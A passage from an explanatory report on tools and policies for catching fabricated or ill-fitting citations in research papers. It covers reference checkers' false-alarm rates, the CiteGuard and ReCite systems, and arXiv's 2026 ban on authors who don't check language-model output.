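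False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where nearly all references are real. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 in 10,000 references in PubMed Central are fabricated. At the rates in the table, HalluCiteChecker would catch about 15 of those 27 and wrongly flag about 2,800 real references, or roughly 190 false alarms for each fabricated reference it found. The ratio for RefChecker is about the same. Three documents are a very small sample, and the tools may do better on others, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall about 200-fold before most flagged references were fabricated.

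A missing entry doesn't prove that a work was invented, because an old thesis or a report from a small institute may not be in any of the databases. The search also fails if the tool garbles the title when extracting the reference from a PDF. Database records can have missing or wrong details, and some databases limit how many searches a program can make. Gaps in the databases are probably not the main cause of the false alarms, since Hallucinator searches at least eight databases and wrongly flagged more references than HalluCiteChecker, which searches three.

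Some fabricated papers now have entries in Google Scholar, so finding an entry doesn't prove that a work exists either. Badalova and Mayr recommend using these tools for a first screening, then checking flagged references by hand. That is practical for an author with 40 references, but much less so for a publisher with thousands of papers.

### Checking whether the cited paper fits

A database search also can't show whether a real paper is the right one to cite. *ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim about how well the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, processes language. A paper that applies the Transformer to images shares many words with the claim but doesn't support it.

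One way to test a citation is to hide it and have a model search for the paper that belongs there. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed one citation from each of 130 passages from computer science papers. Their system searches a database of papers, looks for relevant passages inside them, and can request the sentences around the missing citation. With the model DeepSeek-R1, it named the originally cited paper 68.1% of the time, close to the 69.2% that people achieved. With GPT-4o, it did so 45.1% of the time.

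Near-human accuracy may not be enough for a checker, since people also failed on nearly a third of the passages. A journal that flagged every citation that differed from the system's choice would flag about 32% of the citations in this set. Most of those are presumably fine, because several papers are often suitable. When Choi and colleagues also counted other suggestions that experts judged acceptable, the DeepSeek-R1 version found an acceptable paper within five attempts 82.6% of the time. The test used only citations that human authors had chosen, so it doesn't show how many bad citations the system would catch.

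Results were worse in other fields. With a third model, Kimi-K2, the system found the cited paper for 59.7% of the computer science passages but only 28.3% of 20 biomedical ones.

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether the citation is correct. Choi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the judge, and it was too strict, unlike the lenient judges described earlier. Every citation it accepted was correct, but it accepted only 16% or 17% of the correct ones when it had the paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when it had the full text. They attribute this to the model's lack of specialist knowledge, which led it to reject papers over small differences in terminology. A system that deleted every citation this judge rejected would lose most of its correct ones.

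ReCite adds citations to a draft instead of checking the ones already there. It uses three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each trained for one job. The first marks the places that need a citation. The second identifies why each citation is needed and chooses search terms. The third searches a database of real papers and compares the candidates with the claim. If none fits, it rewrites the query and searches again.

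Huang and colleagues removed the citations from 200 paragraphs of computer science papers and had ReCite put them back. It identified where the citations belonged with an F1 of about 90%. When it also had to name the exact paper the author had cited, F1 fell to 39.2%, compared with 33.1% for the best of the much larger general models. When a model judge could accept a suitable substitute, the score was 55.1%.

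Because ReCite takes its papers from a real database, it can't cite one that doesn't exist. Its check of whether a paper supports the claim is much weaker, since it uses only each candidate's title, abstract, authors, year and citation count. That may be enough to reject the paper about images, but not to confirm a result that appears only in a table. Replacing the trained checking model with an untrained one lowered the strict score by only about 1 point and the lenient score by about 4, so most of ReCite's advantage came from its other two parts.

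A system can also withhold an answer that looks poorly supported. GopherCite did this when an answer's reward score was low. This check, too, depends on how accurately the scoring model rates support.

### Making authors responsible

Authors, reviewers and publishers can catch faulty references that software misses, but they often don't. The fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit had all reached a public archive of published papers, and they were more common in review articles, which guidelines for doctors often rely on. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder.

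In May 2026, arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who don't check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that authors are responsible for everything in a paper they sign, however they produced it. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check the output, he added, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). His examples of such evidence, reported by 404 Media, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the authors to fill in a table with their real results.

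After the ban, arXiv will take an author's new papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them, according to ETV Bharat (2026). In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work in a number of cases, depending on the offence, and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers. He also presented the ban as stricter enforcement of existing rules. arXiv had already told authors they were responsible for incorrect references from AI tools.

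arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. A moderator then has to flag the violation and a section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal. Human confirmation is essential given how often reference checkers are wrong. Even if a checker wrongly flagged only 1% of real references, a third of honest papers with 40 references would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^40 = 33%).

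All of a paper's authors normally share the blame. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration, though it may still suspend the person who submitted the paper. arXiv treats adding an author without their knowledge as serious misconduct and generally refers it to the institutions involved.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools are available, but testing and installing them is difficult because they soon go out of date as AI systems change and authors adapt.

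The ban gives authors a strong reason to check that their references exist, which takes a few minutes with a search engine. It gives them less reason to check that each paper supports the sentence citing it. Someone has to read the source to find a mismatch, and because people misread papers too, a mismatch is rarely incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked a chatbot's work.
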